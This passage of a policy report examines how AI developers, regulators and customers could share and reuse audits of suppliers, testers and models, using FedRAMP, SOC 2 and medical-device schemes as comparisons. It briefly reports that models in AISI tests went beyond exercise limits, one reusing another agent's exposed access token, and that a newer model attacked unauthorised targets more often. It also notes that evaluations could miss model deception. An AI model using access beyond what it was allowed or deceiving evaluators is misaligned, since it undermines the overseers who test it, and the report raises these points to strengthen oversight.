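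In a separate incident that summer, the UK's AISI, which also tests models for several developers, deliberately gave the models internet access, and some of them went beyond the limits of the exercise. According to OpenAI, its model reused an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed. A shared tester therefore has to isolate its customers' models from each other as well as from the outside world.

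### How audit reports treat subcontractors

Service companies in other sectors have used one audit for many customers for decades. A payroll firm with 500 corporate customers can hire one auditor and give every customer the report, instead of admitting 500 auditors. ISAE 3402 is the international standard for such reports when the service affects customers' financial accounts. SOC 2, a type of report developed by the American accountants' professional body, is more useful for AI suppliers because it covers areas such as security and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers whether the company's controls are suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to 12 months.

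Suppose Corran has a Type 2 SOC 2 report for the year to 30 September. It stores its data with Skerry and finds many of its workers through Fenwick, a small recruitment agency. The auditor can deal with these subcontractors in two ways.

Under the **carve-out method**, the auditor excludes Skerry's controls and states this in the report. The report describes what Skerry does for Corran and lists the controls that Corran assumes Skerry has, such as keeping unauthorised people out of the data centre. The auditor still examines how Corran monitors Skerry. Larkfield then has to get Skerry's own report and check that it covers those controls over the same period.

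Under the **inclusive method**, the auditor also examines Fenwick's relevant controls, such as how it confirms applicants' identities, and covers both companies in one opinion. Fenwick has to open its records and make a formal written statement about its controls. This is practical for a small agency that depends on Corran's business. A cloud company with thousands of customers is unlikely to agree to it for each of them, so audits usually carve out the cloud.

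Carve-outs can leave a gap even when every report is accurate. Corran's auditor may leave out Skerry, and Skerry's auditor may leave out the security company that guards its buildings. If Larkfield reads only these two reports, it may not notice that neither auditor examined the guards.

The report also lists complementary user entity controls, which are what each customer must do for Corran's controls to work. For example, Corran might require Larkfield to tell it when an employee leaves, so it can close their account. If Larkfield forgets, the former employee can keep downloading training data from Corran, even if the auditor found no problems with Corran's controls.

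Reports also go out of date. If Larkfield needs assurance up to 31 December, Corran's managers can sign a bridge letter stating that they know of no material change since 30 September. Such letters usually cover no more than about three months. The auditor doesn't check them, and managers who sign one honestly can still be wrong. According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July, so Irregular could have signed such a letter in good faith in June.

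### What to check at the labelling firm and what at each customer

An auditor can check some things about a shared supplier once for all developers. Other things depend on how each developer uses the supplier, so they need a separate check at each developer. The table, which is original to this report, divides the checks this way for Corran, and a developer could adapt it to other suppliers.

| Subject | Check once at Corran | Check at Larkfield and again at Penhale |
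|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Screening of workers; prompt closure of old accounts | Which files the developer uploads, and who has an account |
| Separation of customers | Workers on one project cannot open another's files | Whether the files reveal secret plans unnecessarily |
| Quality of labels | Training, supervision, agreement between workers | Whether the instructions ask for the right thing |
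| Tampering | Detection of workers who collude or paste in a chatbot's answers | Tests of delivered data before it goes into training |
| Delivery | Accurate digests for finished files | Whether the pipeline rejects a file whose digest is wrong |
| Incidents | How Corran finds problems and warns customers | Who receives the warning and can stop training |

Suppose both developers ask Corran to mark dangerous answers in a set of 10,000. Larkfield's instructions cover weapons and poisons but omit hacking. Corran's workers follow them perfectly and mark as safe 400 answers that explain how to break into computers. Penhale's instructions include hacking, so its labels are fine. An audit of Corran would find nothing wrong, and Larkfield would still train its next model on 400 mislabeled answers.

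Suppose some of Corran's workers secretly use a chatbot to do the grading. That affects both developers, and a single check at Corran could expose it. Each developer can also look for signs of this by mixing in examples whose correct labels it already knows. If Corran promises an error rate of 2 per cent, Larkfield should expect about four mistakes in 200 such examples. If it finds 16, it should not use any of the delivery until Corran can explain the mistakes.

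Audits of testing firms need the same division. An auditor could examine Irregular's staff, access rules and monitoring once for all its customers, but each developer would still have to confirm that the machines and the model's instructions match. Irregular plans to write down each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers, which would give the auditor a written record to compare. Irregular also says it typically completes a set of tests in 48 to 72 hours, so a yearly audit can't cover every set-up, but an automated check of the connection before each run could.

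### One audit for five customers, or five audits

Suppose an audit misses a serious defect at a supplier 5 per cent of the time, and five developers use that supplier. If they share one audit, there is a 5 per cent chance that all five remain exposed. If they commission five independent audits, the chance that every auditor misses the defect is

0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0000003

or about one in 3.2 million. But the chance that at least one auditor misses it is

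1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 22.6 per cent

If the developers keep their findings to themselves, the average number left exposed is 0.25 with either one shared audit or five separate ones. But if the shared audit fails, every developer is exposed at once, which is worse if customers need to switch to another developer in an emergency. With five audits, the risk is much lower if the developers share their findings, because one successful audit can protect them all.

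The figure of one in 3.2 million depends on the auditors making unrelated mistakes, and they probably won't if they all follow the same checklist. Let *c* be the chance that the defect is something the checklist leaves out, in which case every auditor misses it. Let *q* be the chance that an individual auditor misses a defect that the checklist does include. The chance that all five miss it is then

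*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*<sup>5</sup>

Suppose *c* is 1 per cent and *q* is about 4 per cent. Each auditor still misses 5 per cent of defects overall, but all five miss the same defect 1 per cent of the time, about 32,000 times as often as if their errors were independent.

| Arrangement | All five exposed | At least one exposed | Average number exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared audit | 5% | 5% | 0.25 |
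| Five independent audits, findings private | 0.00003% | 22.6% | 0.25 |
| Five independent audits, findings shared | 0.00003% | 0.00003% | Almost 0 |
| Five audits with one checklist, findings private | 1% | 19.4% | 0.25 |
| Five audits with one checklist, findings shared | 1% | 1% | 0.05 |
| Two independent audits, findings shared | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.01 |

The percentages are invented, and the table assumes that every developer acts on a warning, but the last two rows are still a useful comparison. Two audits with really different methods protect the group better than five with the same checklist, and cost less than half as much. A sensible arrangement for Corran would be one thorough shared audit and a smaller one by a second team that doesn't see the first team's checklist.

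The checklist stops a careless auditor from skipping obvious checks and lets customers compare suppliers. It could reduce the 5 per cent error rate enough to justify some loss of independence. The second team could start without a checklist and try to obtain Larkfield's data by any lawful means.

The same calculation applies to auditors that several developers share. If METR's tests cannot detect some kind of deception, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could both deceive in that way and still pass.

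### How aircraft and car makers pool their audits

Aircraft makers have pooled some of their supplier audits since 1990 through a programme called Nadcap. It covers processes such as welding and heat treatment, where a flaw can be very hard to see in the finished part. A nonprofit, the Performance Review Institute, runs the programme and sends the auditors. Buyers such as Boeing and Airbus write the criteria with suppliers in specialist groups. The buyers' engineers review the audits and decide who passes, and the buyers can look up the results in a shared database. (Nadcap calls a pass an accreditation, but it is closer to a certificate, because it concerns a supplier's work and not an auditor's competence.) Suppliers with a good record can go 18 or 24 months between audits instead of 12.

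Car makers have had a similar system for information security, called TISAX, since 2017. Their suppliers may handle secret designs years before a car goes on sale. The German car industry's association publishes the criteria, and the ENX Association, which represents car makers, suppliers and their trade bodies, runs the exchange and approves the audit firms. A supplier chooses one of these firms and pays for the assessment, which is valid for up to three years. The supplier also decides which customers can see the result and in how much detail.

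For AI, Nadcap's approach would give developers more information, while TISAX's would give suppliers more privacy. Under TISAX's rules, Corran could decline to show Penhale a bad result, although Penhale would probably guess that it was bad. Under Nadcap's rules, developers would have to let their rivals' engineers judge a company that holds the developers' secrets. An independent panel might be better, since a few developers who all depend on Corran could be tempted to set standards that it can easily meet.

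There is little independent evidence that either scheme saves money or improves quality. The organisations that run them claim that pooling reduces duplicate audits, which is plausible, but studies comparing costs or defects with and without pooling are hard to find.

AI developers could save time by pooling their audits of shared suppliers. Suppose five developers share 20 suppliers, and a full audit takes 15 working days, 12 at the supplier and three on the developer's own arrangements with it. If every developer audits every supplier, that is 100 audits and 1,500 days. If they audit each supplier once and share the results, that part takes 240 days, and the 100 separate checks of developers' own arrangements take another 300. The total is 540 days, a saving of 64 per cent. Adding a second, independent 12-day audit of each supplier would raise the total to 780 days, still a saving of 48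 per cent.

### Keeping secrets from rivals

An auditor shared by several AI companies learns things about each that the others would want to know. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have this concern about evaluators who work inside their offices. One person familiar with the talks said the measures under discussion included having the developer's staff watch the evaluators and forbidding evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time.

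A ban on individuals would be tolerable, because METR could send different people to each company, but a ban on whole organisations would do much more harm because there are so few of them. However, a strict barrier between separate teams would stop METR's people at Anthropic from warning their colleagues if they found a fault in a tool that OpenAI also uses. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Contracts like this need an exception for faults in shared suppliers, agreed before anyone finds such a fault. Irregular and OpenAI both want clearer procedures for sharing information about incidents.

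A change in ownership can also make a neutral supplier risky. When Meta bought 49 per cent of the labelling firm Scale AI in 2025, OpenAI and other customers wound down their work with it. Such a change should therefore trigger a review of how the supplier keeps its customers' work separate, even if its staff and computers stay the same.

Competition law is another constraint. In the EU and the United States, rivals may not coordinate their prices or output, and exchanging sensitive business information can be evidence of coordination or illegal in itself. Both can be true even if the information passes through an auditor. If the audit of Corran mentioned that Penhale had ordered 40,000 hours of work on medical conversations for delivery in March, Larkfield would learn roughly what its rival planned to launch and when.

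The developers also have to be careful about what they decide together. Larkfield and Penhale can each decide independently to stop using Corran after reading the same report, but if they agree to drop it, Corran could accuse them of a boycott. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more favourable to common standards when anyone affected can help to write them, the process is open, and nobody has to adopt the result.

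A pooled audit could satisfy most of these concerns if an independent body held the full report. Developers would get the result of each check and a description of any confirmed defect, but no prices, volumes or customers' names. Corran would have a chance to correct mistakes first, and each developer would decide alone whether to keep buying. Warnings about urgent faults should not have to wait for that process, so Corran's contracts could require it to alert every affected customer within 24 hours, without revealing which one found the problem.

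## One audit accepted by many customers and regulators

An audit of Larkfield could interest a more varied group than an audit of Corran. The hospital group, an insurer, a US state and a European regulator might all want to use it, although the auditor wrote it for Larkfield, which paid for it. Each has its own questions and legal duties. If nobody has agreed in advance how they can use the report, the cautious choice for each is to commission another audit.

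### What a relying party needs in writing

Six terms would let the hospital group rely on a report that somebody else commissioned:

1. Shared criteria. A pass has to mean what the group needs it to mean. If the auditor allowed the chatbot to comply with up to 1 per cent of dangerous requests, a pass is no use to a group whose own limit is 0.1 per cent.
2. A stated scope. The report lists the model versions, products and dates that the auditor examined, and whatever the auditor left out.
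3. Access to the full report. A summary may omit the one exception that matters to a hospital.
4. Notice of changes. Larkfield promises to report changes that could affect a finding, by a fixed deadline.
5. The right to ask for more. The group can question the auditor, see the evidence behind a finding or run a test of its own.
6. Liability for error. The contract settles who pays if the auditor was careless and the group suffers a loss.

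Liability is usually the hardest of these to get. In 1924, the accounting firm Touche, Niven signed 32 copies of a rubber importer's balance sheet, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. The importer was insolvent, and a lender called Ultramares lost money. New York's highest court ruled in 1931 that Ultramares could sue the accountants for fraud but not for carelessness. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that allowing suits for carelessness would expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

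Many American courts have since allowed claims from specific people who the auditor knew would rely on the report. The hospital group should therefore ask the auditor for a letter naming it as a relying party. The auditor will probably charge for the extra risk or cap its liability, and an AI auditor with 20 employees couldn't pay a very large claim anyway.

### FedRAMP's presumption of adequacy

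The US government has worked on this problem since 2011 through FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. An independent assessor examines a cloud service's security, and FedRAMP reviews the assessment, which any federal agency can then use.

A 2024 policy published by FedRAMP requires agencies to apply a "presumption of adequacy". Suppose Larkfield's API gets an authorisation at the moderate level, the middle of three levels based on how much harm a breach could do. The parks service must then presume that the assessment is good enough for its own moderate or low-level uses. It can depart from this presumption if the assessment is "wholly or substantially deficient", or if the service has a "demonstrable need" for more security, for example because a law requires extra protection for its data. If the service does more work and issues a new authorisation, it must record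 what was wrong with the old assessment.

The presumption saves the parks service an assessment, but a senior official there must still decide whether to accept the risk and sign the agency's own authorisation. The presumption lapses if Larkfield stops meeting the continuous monitoring requirements.

FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of newer rules, forbids agencies from adding security requirements unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need, though agencies can still ask questions.

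FedRAMP can also accept some evidence from outside government. FedRAMP's *M-24-15 Section V. Automation and Efficiency* calls for criteria under which a widely recognised security certificate could replace a new assessment or serve as a full authorisation. This is mainly for low-impact services, and the provider must still meet FedRAMP's monitoring requirements.

### The 2026 rules and a new model

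FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced a single set of rules, which becomes mandatory on 1 January 2027. The rules open a newer certification route, 20x, to all providers. It uses more automated evidence and less paperwork than the older route, Rev5. Rev5 closes to new applications on 11 June 2027, but FedRAMP will keep existing Rev5 certifications active until at least the end of 2028.

Providers must now report every quarter. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), each report must list incidents, accepted vulnerabilities, major changes and the agencies that use the service directly.

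Providers also no longer need approval in advance for most changes. An industry group had complained in 2023 that approval often took four to 12 months. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) replaces it with notices that depend on the kind of change:

| Kind of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Ordinary software patches | Nothing |
| Adaptive | New models in an approved AI service, if no federal data goes to new services | Notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing |
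| Transformative | A new AI feature that uses federal data in a different way | Announce first plans 30 business days ahead and final plans 10 days ahead, then report afterwards |
| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to a different class | Get a new assessment |

In an emergency, a provider can make any significant change first and complete the notices and assessment afterwards.

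The rule for new models is reasonable for data security, because a new model can run on the same protected servers, but it is a poor fit for AI safety. If OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in an authorised service without sending federal data anywhere new, it would apparently have up to two weeks after the switch to notify agencies. In AISI's simulations, Astra completed attacks on unauthorised targets more than four times as often as Sol. An agency that also cares about the model's behaviour needs a contract that requires earlier notice and allows time to test.

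### How often agencies reuse an authorisation

FedRAMP (2025) counted 350 new agency authorisations that reused earlier work in the year to September 2025. In the same year, 144 services completed FedRAMP, 131 under Rev5 and 13 under 20x. A FedRAMP page last updated on 10 November 2026 lists 559 certified services, 39 of them under 20x.

Reuse varies widely between services. In May 2026, the FedRAMP marketplace listed 36 authorisations and 89 reuses for CrowdStrike's security software, and 51 authorisations and 56 reuses for the file-storage service Box. Many other services had one authorisation and no reuses.

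Knox Systems' *The FedRAMP Marketplace Explained* points out that the reuse count includes authorisations for other products built on a service, which helps explain why one Amazon cloud offering shows 1,079 reuses. A high count therefore doesn't mean that the same number of agencies skipped an audit. None of these figures shows how much time was saved, or whether the agencies that relied on old assessments had more breaches than the others.

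Assessment work is also concentrated. Coalfire, which assesses services for FedRAMP and has an interest in appearing important, says it is associated with 5,950 of 11,738 recorded uses. If its methods missed a type of flaw, that flaw could go undetected across much of the government.

### What a FedRAMP authorisation leaves untested

OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform had received 20x authorisation at the moderate level. Google's Gemini for Government and Perplexity's enterprise service were also on the May list. Each of the three had one authorisation and no reuses, but OpenAI's authorisation was only a few weeks old, so its lack of reuse is weak evidence of a lack of interest.

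The authorisation concerns the security of the service and the government's data. An agency can't infer from it that ChatGPT gives accurate answers, refuses to help with a cyberattack or stays within its instructions. FedRAMP's criteria for prioritising AI services don't cover model behaviour either. They are account controls, separation of customers' data, demand from agencies, a suitable purchasing contract and readiness to meet the 20x requirements within two months (FedRAMP, 2025).

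Suppose the parks service wants Larkfield's chatbot to answer visitors' questions about bears. It can reuse the audit's findings on encryption, access and incident response, but it still has to find out whether the chatbot's advice would put visitors in danger.

### Why reciprocity has disappointed the US armed forces

Under reciprocity, one authority accepts an assessment made for another. The US armed forces have tried it for years. In *Outpaced*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Carroll (2026) concludes that it has fallen short and gives three reasons.

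The officials who approve software have different requirements. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen of these officials, and they don't all use the same procedures or paperwork. Each official cares about only some of the over 1,000 entries in the government's catalogue of security controls, and few write down which ones.

Earlier assessments are also hard to find and compare. Officials cannot search one another's records. If an official hears of a useful assessment, the official who issued the original approval must grant access manually, and someone must then work out which controls apply to the new case.

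Finally, officials have little to gain from accepting an old assessment. They are legally responsible for breaches, but until recently were not held responsible for delays. Reciprocity often becomes what Carroll calls "replication with extra steps", because many project teams give up on reuse and build a new file.

Carroll illustrates this with a hypothetical drone system that has Air Force approval. An Army official looks at the file, struggles with the format, prefers other controls and refuses to approve the system. The evidence is qualitative and comes from government documents and the experience of people who work with the process. Carroll found no consistent data on how long approvals take, so the study identifies plausible causes but can't establish how often reciprocity fails.

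Some of the repetition is justified. A military approval covers the software and the people and procedures around it, so using the same software for another mission can create a different risk. Larkfield's hospital customers can also face different risks if one has staff check every letter and another sends letters automatically.

Congress has started to change the incentives. The defence act for 2025 required the military to develop a policy for accepting security analysis from its other branches, and the act for 2026 added deadlines, appeals and a requirement to explain delays in writing. Carroll wants to go further by making acceptance automatic for defined classes of system that meet published critical controls, with a list of exceptions such as nuclear command.

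FedRAMP's main advantage is that acceptance is the default, so an agency needs a reason to refuse. But a legal default doesn't create trust. In September 2025, almost three years after Congress wrote this default into law, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, was still working on what he called "cultural things" and said, "We need to trust one another" (Federal News Network, *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms*, 2025).

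### One audit for five medical regulators

Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share audits of medical device makers through the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which began full operation in 2017 after a three-year pilot. An auditing organisation that the regulators jointly recognise checks the manufacturer's quality system against the international standard ISO 13485 and each country's own requirements. A full audit takes place every three years, with smaller ones in the years between.

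The five regulators use the reports differently. The FDA accepts them in place of its routine inspections, but still carries out its own when it suspects a problem or needs one before approving a high-risk device. Canada has required the programme's certificate since 2019 for all but the lowest-risk devices. Brazil and Japan can use the reports to avoid some site inspections, and Australia treats them as evidence that a manufacturer meets its rules. Each country still decides which devices may be sold there.

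The auditors grade every fault on the same five-point scale. If they find a very serious fault, several fairly serious ones or signs of fraud, they must warn the regulators within five working days. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator act on a dangerous finding without waiting for the final report.

The regulators judged their own pilot a success, but independent evidence of better or cheaper oversight is hard to find. The number of manufacturers that take part is a poor measure of success, because companies must take part to sell most kinds of device in Canada.

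The medical programme's design would suit AI audits quite well. Larkfield's auditor could examine governance, security and incident handling once, and add a short part for each state or country. But the medical programme doesn't test whether a particular pacemaker works, and AI models would likewise need separate tests.

### Common Criteria certificates across borders

The roughly 30 countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept certificates issued by other members, though only some issue their own. A company can therefore have a firewall certified in Japan and offer it to a government in Canada without repeating the evaluation.

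But the members accept less than they once did. Before 2014, they recognised certificates up to the fourth of seven levels of depth. They now recognise certificates for products that meet jointly written requirements for their type, and other certificates only at the two lowest levels. They made the change because they wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce and compare, which was difficult when each evaluation had its own requirements.

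A member can also refuse a certificate if it conflicts with the member's laws or if the product will protect classified information. Each government can set stricter requirements for what it buys. To maintain trust, members periodically send experts to check how the others run their schemes.

There is little evidence that the certificates improve security. In 2006, the US Government Accountability Office found that the American scheme lacked performance measures and that its effectiveness was difficult to document.

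AI regulators might have to start in the same modest way. They could probably agree fairly soon on how to check who can copy a model's weights. They would find it much harder to accept another country's test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon, because a mistake could be catastrophic and the test may be secret.

The table compares the four schemes on the six terms.

| Term | FedRAMP | US military | Medical device programme | Common Criteria |
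|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared criteria | One federal rulebook | One framework, but each official chooses the controls | ISO 13485 plus national additions | Joint requirements for each type of product |
| Scope | A cloud service | A system used for a mission | A manufacturer's quality system | One version of a product in a stated set-up |
| Full report | Agencies can request it | The official who issued the approval controls access | The regulators receive it | Public summary; the detailed report stays private |
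| Notice of changes | Before or after, depending on the change | Large changes may need review, but "large" is vague | The manufacturer tells the auditor | Each changed version needs a review |
| Asking for more | Only for a stated reason | Largely up to the official | Regulators can inspect for themselves | Members can refuse or set stricter rules |
| Liability for error | The agency accepts the risk | The official accepts the risk | Each regulator answers for its own decisions | The arrangement is not legally binding |

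None of the four compensates a relying party for a bad audit. Governments can accept this because they can inspect, fine or ban the supplier. The hospital group has no such powers, so it needs the liability term more than governments do.

### What US state laws accept

Three US states now have laws about the safety of frontier developers. Illinois is the only one of them that requires an outside audit.

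The governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its audit rule covers developers above the same revenue and computing thresholds as California's Senate Bill 53. From 2028, an independent auditor must assess each developer's internal controls and compliance with the Act every year. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report with a summary, and to send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million.

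In Illinois, the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have expertise in the safety of frontier models. Auditors have generally accepted standards for company accounts but not yet for AI safety, so two Illinois audits could differ greatly in depth.

An auditor working under Illinois's SB 315 could presumably use evidence from an existing security audit, but would still have to reach a conclusion about that Act. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the bill as providing for "interoperability with certain regulatory regimes", without naming them. A comparable clause in California's Senate Bill 53 covers only incident reporting, so the Illinois clause may not let a developer submit another state's audit.

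California has started to regulate AI auditors. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the governor signed Assembly Bill 1405 on 9 September 2026. From 2029, auditors must register with the state before they offer or carry out AI audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor may not review its own earlier work and must keep its reports for at least ten years. The summary gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for opening the register.

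Senate Bill 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditors called independent verification organisations. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, a court can treat an audit under this law as relevant but not conclusive.

It also has the clearest reuse rule of any of these laws. The state agency must allow reports and audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements" to count. Somebody would first have to compare the two sets of requirements and fill any gaps. An Illinois audit looks like a good candidate, but nobody can be sure until the agency publishes its criteria, due by 1 May 2027.

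New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York does not require an audit, so the Illinois report would not replace one, but Larkfield could mention the Illinois audit in its New York disclosures and use the findings to check that those disclosures are true.

The auditor can make reuse between states much easier by recording facts as well as verdicts. Suppose Larkfield reported a serious incident ten days after learning of it. That meets California's 15-day limit but misses the 72-hour limit in Illinois and New York. A verdict of "reported on time" would be true only in California, but a record that the report took ten days would be useful in all three states.

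### What the EU accepts

The EU's AI Act allows some reuse for high-risk systems. If a hiring tool has a certificate under an official EU cybersecurity scheme, regulators must presume that it meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. The presumption doesn't extend to accuracy or human oversight. The Act also lets assessment bodies from outside the EU do the work of notified bodies, but only if the EU has an agreement with their country.

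There is no equivalent rule for accepting a US state audit of a general-purpose model such as Assistant. An American firm's test could still count as one of the external evaluations in the Code of Practice if it covered the right model version and met the Code's standards. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

### Recommendations and a federal bill

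On 18 September 2026, California's governor ordered the state agency to work with national experts on stronger measures. They had to consider whether verification organisations should work inside frontier companies and check their safety frameworks and risk assessments. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that they would also recommend whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit. Such standards could make it much easier to reuse an audit, since Illinois has no detailed criteria of its own. The recommendations were due to the governor by 16 November, but a public copy was not easy to find shortly afterwards.

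The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. The Republican Jay Obernolte supports it, and the Democrat Ted Lieu has called for a committee vote. A national test could become a shared basis for state audits, but only if the states accepted it or Congress overrode their laws.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes four layers of control in the one-page document:

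1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it reveals.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees both sets of reports.

This is a sensible structure, but the accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It also doesn't define an independent auditor, set qualifications, choose test methods or require companies to publish the results, which leaves out nearly everything a relying party would need. Larkfield could hire a team to attack its models for three months, Penhale could hire one to read its policies for a week, and both could claim to have met the third layer.

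Customers and regulators who rely on an audit should also worry about who chose the auditor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared this to the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. Such a fund would also help others reuse an audit, because the auditor would no longer depend on the goodwill of the company it examined.

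The accord suggests that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense. For now, a customer who hears that a developer has had an "accord audit" should ask to see the audit's scope and methods before relying on it.

### One report for Illinois, Brussels and a hospital

Suppose all these laws apply to Larkfield, and its auditor finishes a report on 2028 in March 2029. The report covers governance, security, incident handling and the company's safety framework. It also includes outside tests of Assistant for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Larkfield sends it to Illinois, to the AI Office in Brussels and to the hospital group.

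| Who receives it | What they can accept | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Nearly all of it, if the auditor is independent and qualified | A conclusion on compliance with the Act, an explanation of every deviation, and a redacted public copy |
| AI Office | Findings on governance and security, and tests of the right model version | A Model Report, a test for harmful manipulation, and tests for any other risk or version the audit missed |
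| Hospital group | Findings on governance, security and incident handling | Tests of the chatbot on its own letters, checks on patient privacy, notice of changes, and a right to rely on the report |

Illinois has the easiest task because it is asking about the past. If Larkfield complied with the Act throughout 2028, launching a new model in February 2029 doesn't change that.

The AI Office has two problems with the report. The Illinois law covers catastrophic risks such as help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and escape from human control, but not harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code always includes. An audit designed for Illinois would therefore probably not test for it. The report may also be too late. If Larkfield released Assistant in June 2028, the Code required the external evaluation before then, and a test done the following March can't replace it.

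Reusing the evidence in the other direction would work better. Larkfield could commission the external tests to the EU's standard before each release. The Illinois auditor could then check those tests, repeat a sample and use them the following spring as evidence of how Larkfield manages risk.

The hospital group has the most additional work to do relative to its resources. The auditor may have found that the chatbot's data is safe and its incident team competent, but nobody has checked whether the chatbot confuses milligrams with micrograms in a letter to a patient. The group should test that itself and insist on the full report under a confidentiality agreement, because the public copy could omit a fault in the service the group uses. According to LegiScan's summary, the Illinois law gives private parties no right to sue, so the group can't rely on that law for compensation.

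Suppose the shared work on governance and security takes 40 days, and the additional work takes 10 days for Illinois, 80 for the EU and 15 for the hospital group. Three separate audits would take 225 days, while one shared audit with three additions would take 145, a saving of 36 per cent. Over half of those 145 days would be spent testing one model for the EU. The hospital group would never have paid for a 40-day audit of Larkfield, so it benefits by getting better evidence than a questionnaire could provide.

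The three would also react differently if Larkfield released a new version of Assistant in June 2029. Illinois could wait for the next annual audit. The AI Office would expect a Model Report for the new version. The hospital group would have to repeat its tests on the letters before it switched.

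## Testing whether reused audits can be trusted

Sharing the Larkfield audit saves 80 days of work, but this is worthwhile only if the reused findings are still right. If a fifth of them are out of date, the hospital group has saved money but knows less about its chatbot than it would have from a new audit. A supervisor could test the findings in four ways: repeat a random sample of the reused checks, have two auditors examine the same developer separately, plant known faults with the developer's consent, or review every certificate after something goes wrong. Regulators in other sectors use versions of these tests, but none seems to be routine for AI audits.

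### Repeating a random sample

An accreditor could draw 60 reused findings at random from all the certificates in a scheme and have somebody repeat the checks from scratch. Suppose no result changes. If *p* is the true share of wrong findings, the chance of such a clean sample is

(1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>

This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/60</sup>, or about 4.9 per cent. The accreditor can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most about 5 per cent of the reused findings are wrong, though the true figure might be zero.

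A single changed result in 60 repeats would raise the bound to 7.7 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent would take 299 clean repeats, which would be difficult in a field with a few dozen organisations. If a repeat exposes a wrong finding only 80 per cent of the time, the bound after 60 clean repeats is about 6 per cent.

### What a clean sample can hide

The 60 findings might come from just three developers, with 20 each. If Larkfield makes its lists of dependencies badly, many of its old findings could be wrong for the same reason, so its 20 findings may be hardly more informative than one. In the extreme case, the accreditor effectively has three observations instead of 60, and the bound rises to 63 per cent. For milder cases, survey statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of findings per developer and *r* measures how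 alike those findings are, from 0 to 1. With *m* at 20 and *r* at 0.2, the 60 findings count as about 12.5, and the bound is about 21 per cent.

In a small scheme, the accreditor can recheck a large share of the reused findings. If there are only 100, and the accreditor repeats 60 of them at random and finds no errors, it can be 95 per cent confident that at most three of the other 40 are wrong. But repeating that many removes most of the savings from reuse.

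The bound also treats all mistakes alike, so an outdated job title in the incident plan counts as much as an open route to the weights. If one finding in 1,000 is wrong in a way that could lead to disaster, 60 random repeats have only a 6 per cent chance of including it. Auditors would do better to repeat every check where a mistake could be catastrophic and sample only the rest.

All of this depends on the sample being random, which is hard to ensure. Suppose the accreditor draws 100 findings but can't repeat 40 of them because Larkfield has deleted the logs or retired the model. It finds no errors in the other 60. If half of the 40 it couldn't repeat are wrong, the error rate in the sample is 20 per cent. The accreditor should count those 40 as unresolved. Findings that can't be repeated are a realistic worry, since most attempts to re-run stages from the small public pipelines described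 earlier failed.

Larkfield also shouldn't know in advance which findings the accreditor will choose. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, apply this principle to AFTUNE, a system for checking that a cloud company has fine-tuned a model as agreed. The company hands over digests of its records before the customer chooses which blocks of the work to check. A customer who checks ten of 1,000 blocks has about a 65 per cent chance of catching a company that tampered with 100 of them, but a 1 per cent chance if it tampered with only one.

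### Two auditors who don't compare notes

Repeating old checks can't reveal a problem that none of them looked for, but a second auditor who starts from scratch might find it. The overlap between the two auditors' findings also gives a rough idea of how much both missed.

Suppose the first auditor finds 20 problems at Larkfield and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second auditor found half of the problems the first one found, so a reasonable guess is that the second found half of all the problems. If 15 is half, the total is 30. Between them the auditors found 25, so about five remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

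A shared checklist would spoil the estimate. The second auditor might find 15 problems that are all on the first auditor's list, and the formula would give a total of 20, which implies that the two auditors together missed nothing.

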